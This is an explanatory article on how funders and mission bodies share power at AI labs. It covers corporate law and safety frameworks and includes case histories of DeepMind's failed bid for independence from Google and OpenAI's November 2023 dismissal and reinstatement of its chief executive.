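# Conflicts between financial oversight and mission leadership in AI lab governance

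## Who decides what in an AI company

AI labs are companies that train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They need very large sums of money, and several have also committed themselves to a public mission. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and states a public purpose in its charter, the founding document a company files with the state.

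Financial oversight is the control that a company's funders exercise, either directly, as investors or a parent company, or through finance executives and the directors whom shareholders elect. Mission leadership belongs to the people and bodies whose job is to put the public purpose ahead of returns, such as a nonprofit board, a trust or the head of a safety team. One person can easily have both roles. For example, a founder who runs the company speaks for its mission in public and also has to raise the next round of funding.

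### Money, computing power and release

Financial overseers and mission leaders mostly disagree over how much money to raise and on what terms, how to divide it among competing projects, and when to release a model.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that the figure would move towards $5 or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. On commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing by October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Many such commitments last for years, so whoever signs them also partly decides how much revenue the company will need later,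 and therefore how long it can afford to hold a product back.

The scarce resource inside an AI company is computing power, or compute, which comes from the specialised chips that train and run models. The same chips can train the next model, answer customers' questions or test whether the last model is safe, but time spent on one task is unavailable for the others. One cloud company, in a document that FTC staff obtained, wrote that the quality of results across a broad range of AI tasks depends mostly on how much training compute a developer can use. The allocation of chips therefore determines what the company works on, even after the board has approved an annual budget. The chief executive and the heads of research usually decide that allocation, with little involvement from shareholders.

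Release authority is the power to approve, delay or stop a model's deployment. It may be less decisive than it looks, even when a company plans to publish a model's files, which it can never recall. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions. Earlier choices about which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor may leave a board little to decide.

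Company law sets a default for who holds these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board of directors manages the business or directs its management unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders do not run the business, as the online law textbook Open Casebook explains. They elect directors, can normally remove them, and must consent to some major transactions. A parent company that owns every share can therefore replace the whole board, which gives it final control over budget, priorities and release.

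The board in turn usually appoints the chief executive, who makes most decisions about spending and compute and normally decides when to release a model. The board can also delegate most of its powers to a committee of directors. A board safety committee (Anthropic has one, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported) can therefore have real power to stop a release, if the board's resolution grants it. An internal safety team ranks lowest, since its members are employees and any authority they have comes from a policy or promise their superiors made.

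### Being told, being asked, stopping and appointing

"Oversight" covers rights of very different strength. The weakest is the right to be informed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, for a time had a nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of important decisions. With a right to advise, the decision-maker must also hear the adviser's view before acting, but need not follow it.

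Under Anthropic's safety policy, as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether to deploy a model. Before going ahead, they shared the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The company also consulted the trust on changes to the policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded such policies, quotes these provisions and gave Anthropic 75 per cent for having a governing body besides the board that oversees decisions. That mark is generous, because under the provisions quoted the trust was told of releases and consulted on policy changes but could not block either.

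The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board has the authority to halt a release, according to Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University. A veto like this lets its holder block a model over everyone else's objections, but it doesn't let them move chips from the next product to safety research.

The power to appoint and dismiss people affects every decision, but slowly and indirectly. Anthropic's trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but the company's filing gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted. The trust would have to choose directors willing to do so. The power to appoint and dismiss also determines how strong other rights are. A safety chief with a written veto can use it only until the chief executive dismisses them, if the chief executive has that power. Rosenbacke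 and colleagues would ask who can fire any given supervisor and who pays that person's pension. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the subject, but the test is a good one.

### Whom directors must serve

Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors or trustees to act on behalf of a beneficiary. The beneficiary depends on the kind of organisation.

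In an ordinary Delaware company, directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a duty of loyalty, which bars them from putting their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, pairs these duties with the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. Shareholders can sue when directors fall short, often through a derivative action, brought on the company's behalf. Directors have more room for caution than the phrase "maximise profit" suggests, since a board that delays a dangerous product can usually defend the delay as good for the business in the long run. It would struggle only if it said it meant to sacrifice shareholders' interests for the benefit of outsiders.

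A charity has no shareholders. According to an article from Digital Planet, a research programme at Tufts, its directors owe duties of care, loyalty and obedience, the last being a duty to serve the organisation's mission. Since nobody has a claim on the profits, nobody has an investor's reason to sue, and enforcement falls largely to public officials. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Ebrahim thinks the attorneys general let the public down. This shows the weakness of relying on officials, since members of the public who disagree with their decision have few other ways to challenge it.

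The public benefit corporation sits between these two forms, and both OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic have adopted it. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines it as a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. But directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. They meet their duty to stockholders and the company if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter says otherwise, a director's failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director had no conflict of interest. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying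 damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public interest, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a private company worth $500 billion, a valuation OpenAI had passed by early 2026, 2 per cent is about $10 billion of stock. If the same company were listed, $2 million of stock would be enough. In both cases the plaintiffs are investors, who are unlikely defenders of the public interest.

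*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) quotes an essay by Andrew Kassoy, a co-founder of B Lab, a nonprofit network that promotes socially responsible business. Kassoy called the public benefit corporation form a good start for OpenAI but no guarantee of accountability. The statute supports his view, because directors have a defence under it whether they hold back a profitable model for the public's sake or release it.

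### Owning more and appointing no one

Who chooses a company's directors is a separate question from whom the directors must serve, and the charter can set almost any rule for choosing them. In an invented example, Larkfield AI has 100 million ordinary shares and seven directors. A charitable foundation holds 25 million shares, a cloud-computing company holds 30 million, and employees and investment funds hold 45 million. If Larkfield pays out $1 billion in profits, the foundation receives $250 million, the cloud company $300 million, and the employees and funds $450 million. But the foundation also holds a single special voting share, which earns nothing and carries the sole right to elect the directors.

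Suppose the directors postpone a new model and the cloud company wants them out. Even if every employee and every fund sided with it, so that the holders of 75 million of the 100 million ordinary shares opposed the board, the directors would stay. The Delaware Code allows a charter to give any class of shares the right to elect directors, and where a class has that right, only its holders can vote to remove those directors without cause. Larkfield's ordinary shareholders cannot choose who runs the company, though they may still have a vote on a merger or a sale of the whole company, and could block one.

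Lawyers call this the separation of ownership from control, and it is much older than AI. In a large listed company, thousands of shareholders own the business while directors and managers run it. Special voting shares create this separation deliberately. OpenAI's nonprofit has a 26 per cent stake in the for-profit company and appoints its entire board, while Microsoft, with 27 per cent, appoints no directors. Anthropic's trust elects the company's directors through shares with no claim on profits. Ebrahim infers from the 26 per cent stake that OpenAI's nonprofit board gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. Judged by the formal rights he lists, this is a mistake, because the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of the shares but kept the power to appoint the board.

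### Power without votes

His worry makes better sense as a claim about informal power, the ability to get one's way without a legal right to it. Suppose Larkfield has six months of cash and needs $10 billion. The cloud company offers the money on condition that the postponed model ships by spring. The offer changes nobody's legal rights, and the foundation's directors are free to refuse it. But they would then have to find $10 billion elsewhere or start dismissing staff, and each week of searching would make the offer harder to decline.

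Investors do set conditions of this kind. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit form. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* lists what investors can usually do to influence an AI company: complain to management, vote on resolutions, replace the board, sell their shares or sue. A special voting share takes away their power to replace the board, but they can still refuse to invest again, which hurts the company more the sooner its money will run out. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic still had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, enough to free it from any single funder for a while. Its computing commitments, about six times as large, make it more dependent on funders.

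Cloud suppliers have more leverage than other investors because they provide chips as well as money. FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using company documents up to September 2024. Amazon announced a second $4 billion for Anthropic in November 2024, bringing its total to $8 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and Google reportedly held only non-voting shares in Anthropic. Yet in at least one of the three partnerships, the developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. A contract can thus give a supplier influence over releases even if it has no vote on the board. One supplier also noted in an internal document that if its partner failed, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself, so it had less to lose from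 a split than the developer did. FTC staff wrote that the partners had exercised their rights to influence decisions to varying degrees, but the published report conceals many of the details, so it is hard to tell how often the suppliers used their leverage.

Employees have another kind of informal power. Many own shares whose value follows the price investors pay in the latest funding round. A Larkfield engineer with $2 million of stock has $1 million if the next investors halve the valuation. A board decision that frightens investors therefore costs employees money, and they can leave, taking skills the company cannot quickly replace. Digital Planet recounts that when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, investors and employees rebelled, and he was back within five days. Money may not have been the only motive, since people also defend a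 leader they believe in.

### Safety frameworks

Several labs have tried to settle the hardest release decisions in advance through a safety framework, a written policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under such a framework, the company names a dangerous capability, such as substantially helping someone build a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must put specified protections in place before proceeding. Anthropic described its September 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

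How far such a commitment binds depends on who can change it. A charter rule is hard to change because an amendment normally needs a shareholder vote as well as the board's. A framework is ordinary company policy, and whoever adopted it can normally rewrite it. Suppose Larkfield's framework forbids the release of any model that fails a certain test. If the chief executive can move the pass mark or rule that the test was unrepresentative, the framework binds the safety team but not the chief executive. If any amendment or waiver needs the foundation's consent, the foundation has a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that such rules move discretion to whoever defines the trigger, measures it and verifies the result, rather than removing it. They would treat any power to stop a model as unproven until someone has used it or tested it while outsiders watched.

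## DeepMind's attempt to gain legal independence from Google, 2014 to 2021

DeepMind's founders tried to secure a contractual power to stop dangerous AI, though they had not yet built any. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do intellectual work as well as a person. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. As the only shareholder, Google then had final control, so the founders' independence depended largely on what Google had promised them in the sale.

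### The terms of the sale

Google promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google also agreed to set up an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that he believed Google's offer was not the highest and that the founders accepted it partly because of the board, though he had not seen the details of the negotiations (*Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*).

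*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article in 1843 magazine, gives the fullest description of the terms DeepMind obtained. The magazine spoke to 25 people for the article, most of them anonymously. One source described a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that the two companies signed in the year before the acquisition. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, and prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Another source said that all three founders sat on the panel.

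This right was strong on paper because it bound Google. But it covered a technology that nobody had yet built, and it left Google's ordinary powers over money, staff and products intact. Its force would also have depended heavily on who decided whether a system counted as AGI. Neither company published the contract, so outsiders could not check who that was.

By January 2017 DeepMind had refused for three years to say who belonged to its ethics board, what the board discussed or whether it had formally met. In his one on-the-record answer to The Guardian, in January 2016, Hassabis said that the board had convened, that it was internal, and that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) describes a board meeting in August 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who was a member. The board did not meet again, and that December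 Musk helped to found OpenAI, a direct competitor.

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who wrote an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, defended the board's slow start. He said that a board meant for long-term questions should be set up well rather than quickly. That is a fair defence of a board still preparing for its work, but a weak one once the board had stopped meeting. No public evidence shows that the board ever changed or blocked a project.

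The military promise lasted longer. In 2018 Google adopted a similar pledge for the whole company, ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote.

### Who paid for DeepMind

DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, according to Hodson. It spent £200 million on staff and billed £54 million to other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015. In 2019 the loss reached £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind reported its first profit for 2020, about £44 million on revenue of £826 million, but the revenue came from Alphabet companies, so the profit depended on what its owner agreed to pay for its services.

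The founders needed Google's chips as well. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any earlier machine. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate practice games and 64 newer ones to train the program on those games. Google designed these chips for its own data centres. An independent DeepMind would have had to find the money either to rent them from Google or to rebuild its methods around another company's hardware.

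Hassabis had some leverage to persuade Google to leave DeepMind alone, though nothing that obliged it to do so. Many researchers felt more loyalty to him than to Google, and Google preferred giving them some independence to losing them to Facebook or Apple. Successes such as AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, brought Google good publicity. Larry Page, Alphabet's chief executive until December 2019, sympathised with the project.

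DeepMind's health division showed the limits of that goodwill. Suleyman set it up in 2016 to build Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. He promised that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts or services, and he appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers who were free to speak in public. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news came that it would absorb DeepMind's, with three days' notice to the partner hospitals.

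DeepMind told Hodson that hospital contracts would move to Google only if the hospitals consented, and that both sides had agreed on the merger. The reviewers could embarrass DeepMind but could not stop the merger, because the decision to move the division belonged to DeepMind's owner. One reviewer, Mike Bracken, had resigned in December 2017. According to several people familiar with the episode, he had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that its members' freedom to speak had made the governance more radical than Bracken expected.

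### What the founders asked for

DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for a new legal structure. The talks became public in May 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported that they had failed. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*).

In a partial spin-out, Alphabet would have turned DeepMind into a more separate company and given up some of its shares in it. DeepMind would have had its own board and perhaps other investors, while Alphabet would have kept a large stake and a share of any profits. If Alphabet had kept a majority of the votes, it could still have replaced the directors, unless a special voting share prevented this.

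The nonprofit form would have changed more. British law offers a "company limited by guarantee", which has members instead of shareholders. The members each promise to pay a small sum if the company fails, and they normally appoint the directors. Without shares, Alphabet could have chosen the board only if the company's rules gave it that right. Olson describes the founders' version as a "global interest company", in which independent directors would have overseen the use of AGI. Alphabet would have remained DeepMind's main funder and continued to use its work commercially.

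DeepMind's founders wanted independence because they believed such powerful technology should not belong to a single corporation, according to people who spoke to the Journal and are quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). OpenAI had by then responded to the same worry by putting a nonprofit board in control of a for-profit company. Unlike OpenAI's founders, who could write their own rules at the start, DeepMind's had to persuade Google to give up rights it had already bought.

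Neither structure would have funded DeepMind by itself. If Alphabet could have reconsidered its funding every year, an independent board would have faced the same pressure as the directors of a company short of cash. Real independence therefore required Alphabet to commit money for many years to a company it no longer controlled.

### Why the talks failed

In April 2021 Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the bid for independence was over. The Journal's sources said more about what the founders wanted than about why Google refused, so the explanation is partly inference, but the financial reason is clear. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* notes that Google was covering large losses and was eager to make money from the research. Under the founders' plan, Google would have kept funding DeepMind but lost the right to decide what that funding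 produced.

The founders had also lost allies. Page had handed Alphabet to Sundar Pichai, who was already running Google, and Suleyman had left DeepMind for a policy job at Google. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, reports that Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. The reviewer adds that he lacked the political skill for it. Personalities may have affected how long the talks lasted, but a better negotiator probably would not have won them. DeepMind had little to offer that Google did not already own, and its one serious threat, that its researchers would leave, would also have damaged the founders' own project.

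Google had reasonable grounds for wanting the final say, because a company that pays for a technology and sells it to the public will be blamed if the technology does harm. That argument supports control by an accountable owner, but it doesn't address the founders' concern about what happens when the owner's own interests favor the wrong decision.

### Internal review and the merger with Google Brain

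On the same call, Hassabis said that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, and that senior Google executives would fill most of the seats. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* identifies the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council. Tallinn had expected a neutral board in 2014, but by 2021 most of its members worked for Google, which controlled their careers and which the board was meant to restrain.

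DeepMind kept a good deal of day-to-day autonomy for two more years. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in April 2023. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which took on the Gemini models used in Google's products. He seems to have accepted the new priorities. *Book review* quotes him as telling Mallaby "This is wartime" within months of ChatGPT's success.

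The merger gave Hassabis more people, more chips and a larger role in Google's future than he had ever had, so it is hard to call it simply a defeat. But it also removed the distance from Google's products that had protected his research from commercial deadlines.

In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. Its thresholds, called "critical capability levels", cover dangers such as serious help with a cyberattack, and the company tests its models for early warnings that they are approaching one. Under the February 2025 version, when a model sets off a warning, staff write a response plan for review by internal bodies, including the AGI Safety Council, which Legg leads, and the Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework is more specific than anything known about the 2014 board because it names dangers and tests, but it is weaker in one respect, since Google can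 rewrite it alone.

### Who can stop a release in 2026

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day management and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, now runs it as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*.

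Google has not said publicly who has the final word on a release. The reporting line suggests that Kavukcuoglu decides, Pichai can overrule him, and the safety councils review the most dangerous cases. Pichai's memo describes Hassabis's role in models and research as advisory, despite his powerful-sounding new title. This leaves the founder who spent years seeking control over AGI with relatively little authority at a time when he says AGI is close.

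Leaders of Google Cloud, which sells AI to businesses, welcomed the change and expected Kavukcuoglu to steer Gemini more directly towards products, according to a Reuters report relayed in Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*. Some former colleagues had complained that Hassabis put science ahead of near-term revenue, though his allies inside Google rejected this. Kavukcuoglu told staff in a memo that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed and called for "absolute intention and velocity", Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported.

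Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, left on the same day to start a public benefit corporation, with Alphabet as an investor and supplier of computing. He told the New York Times that outside a public company his team might make decisions that did not serve its purely financial interests. This is close to what DeepMind's founders had wanted.

### The late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Critics of the merger argue that commercial deadlines have weakened DeepMind's safety practice. Their best documented example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for significant new models, and made further promises of openness at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

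Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety beforehand, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. But within days anyone with a free account could use the model. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release, which outside experts called thin, and a fuller version in late April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google answered that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

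Google later said in a technical report that the model had not reached any critical capability level, but that its skill at cyberattacks had set off an early warning. Outsiders could not assess that finding while the model was becoming available to the public. The delay does not show that Google skipped tests or released a model it believed to be unsafe, so the episode is good evidence of weaker disclosure but only slight evidence of weaker safety.

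The merger is even harder to blame. OpenAI, which a nonprofit still controlled, released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Competition seems to have pushed both companies the same way despite their different structures. DeepMind was not open before the merger either. In 2016, when it was more independent, it would not name the members of its ethics board.

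Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when it published a model card at launch and a separate report on the framework's tests the same month. A later flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June 2026 but had not appeared by early August. Company sources told Axios that the delay was partly due to low morale, so it may not be a sign of caution.

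## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023

DeepMind's founders never persuaded Google to give an independent board final authority over their technology. OpenAI's nonprofit board had that authority over OpenAI from the start. The board used it to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and within days three of the four directors who had voted him out gave up their seats.

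### A nonprofit board and a capped-profit company

OpenAI at first relied on donations. Its leaders soon decided that donations would never pay for the computing they wanted, and in March 2019 they announced a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise the money while serving its mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. By 2023 it had committed up to $13 billion and held 49 per cent of the company.

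The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and investors had no right to a board seat. Everyone who invested in the company or worked for it signed an agreement that its duty to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles, came before their own returns. Investors also received a warning that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School quote the warning in full in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) and conclude that the directors had no legal duty to protect investors from losses.

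Another rule allowed only a minority of directors to own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But the rule did not cover salaries. By late 2023, three of the six directors were paid executives, and Digital Planet points out that the nonprofit world considers it a conflict of interest to draw a salary from an organisation you oversee.

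The profit cap limited how much investors and employees could take out. In the first funding round, the limit was 100 times the investment. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap after earning $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the last $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI negotiated the profit cap separately with each later investor and expected it to fall. Altman said in 2021 that it was already in single digits, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, which corrects the common belief that every investor's cap was 100 times their investment. Under a hypothetical cap of six times, a $10 million investment could earn at most $60 million.

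A cap on investors' returns has no effect until profits are large, and OpenAI was still losing money in 2023. Until investors reach it, they gain as much from each extra dollar of profit as any other shareholder would. The cap therefore gave OpenAI's backers little reason to be patient, and the board had to rely on its legal control of the company.

### Five days in November

Six people sat on the board on the morning of Friday 17 November. Three were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. The outsiders needed one executive's vote for a majority, and Sutskever voted with them.

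At noon, on a video call without Brockman, the directors told Altman that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. The directors needed nobody's permission to act. Microsoft had no vote and heard about the dismissal only moments beforehand.

Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI and to Murati, but it privately pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. Thrive was also due to lead a purchase of employees' shares that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Employees who had expected to sell some of their shares now had a personal financial reason to want Altman back.

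Altman organised his campaign from his house in San Francisco. In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, he called the operation a "sort of government-in-exile" and said his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. McCauley later testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

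OpenAI's managers also argued with the board about the directors' legal duties. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. In her first public account of that week, an interview in December 2023, Toner described a similar warning from a company lawyer as an attempt to intimidate her (Robison, 2023). The directors had the better legal case, because they owed their duty to the mission and every investor had accepted this in writing, but Kwon had the stronger practical argument, because the nonprofit would have no models left to make safe if the company collapsed.

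The remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). OpenAI had already said in its 2019 announcement that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about the idea, and the merger did not happen.

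On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, together with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team. The offer meant that hundreds of OpenAI employees could threaten to resign without having to look for separate jobs. They could leave together, keep the boss they wanted and work for the company that already supplied OpenAI's computing.

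The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). The directors still had the same legal powers as on Friday, but they could not have run the company with the 70 employees who had not signed.

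The board gave way on 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. He did not rejoin the board until March 2024. D'Angelo remained a director, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer. Elon Musk later sued OpenAI and lost at trial in 2026. During the trial, his lawyer pressed Altman on demanding that the old directors leave and vetting the new board with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Altman said that he had come back at the board's invitation, California Insider reported.

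### What the directors and witnesses said

When the board announced Altman's dismissal on 17 November, the reason it gave publicly was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and had made it harder for them to do their job. It offered no examples, so outsiders could not judge whether the charge was fair. Nadella testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about it, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

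Toner supplied examples six months later, in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her remark that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

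Her later accounts are consistent with this one. Fortune (2026) reported that she described in court a pattern of behaviour with no single cause. In SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, a Swiss public broadcasting interview, she said the board could no longer trust Altman and was not getting the information it needed. Toner voted for the dismissal, so she can speak directly about what the directors believed. She is also defending a decision that led to the loss of her board seat, and her belief that Altman meant to mislead them does not prove that he did. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

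Sutskever's evidence is harder to dismiss because he wrote much of it down before the vote. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and that he had prepared a document at the board's request. He used its 52 pages to accuse Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Mowshowitz, following the New Yorker, reports 70 pages of messages, a figure that may be higher because it covers both Altman and Brockman. Sutskever sent the material as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman.

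In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had put screenshots in the document, many of them from Murati. They show what executives wrote to each other, but readers would need the surrounding conversations to know whether Altman had lied. The document also includes Sutskever's secondhand accounts of some events. When he testified, he held OpenAI stock worth about $7 billion, which gave him a reason not to damage the company, but he also runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

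Murati gave similar testimony. She was concerned that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and she called him deceptive at times, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she signed the letter asking for him back. She could have distrusted Altman and still preferred him to the collapse of the company, so the letter is poor evidence of what employees thought of his honesty.

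### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the relationship between the old board and Altman had broken down and that the directors had lost trust in him. It said they had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had rushed the decision without warning major partners or letting Altman respond to their concerns, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

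WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed the main participants and read internal documents, which gave them much better access than any journalist had at the time. But OpenAI published only a summary of their report, so outsiders cannot test the conclusions against the evidence. OpenAI was also the client, and its new directors owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back and had an obvious interest in ending the dispute. The summary deals mainly with why the board acted and does not say which of the accusations of dishonesty were true.

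WilmerHale concluded that concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products did not cause the dismissal. The board could still have thought the current products were acceptable but feared it would never hear about a dangerous one.

### Safety, honesty and control

News reports in the first days described a fight between people who wanted to sell AI quickly and people who feared it. Fried and Reiter rely partly on these reports when they write that the directors acted at least in part out of concern for safety. Later testimony gives this account only limited support. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati talked mainly about Altman's honesty and how he ran the company, and none described dismissing him to stop a particular model.

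Of the explanations for the dismissal, concern about the chief executive's honesty has the best evidence, though the evidence is weaker than the number of witnesses suggests. Sutskever's document included Murati's screenshots and went to the other directors, so their accounts partly share a source. Still, these people had different jobs and interests, and they described the same habit under oath.

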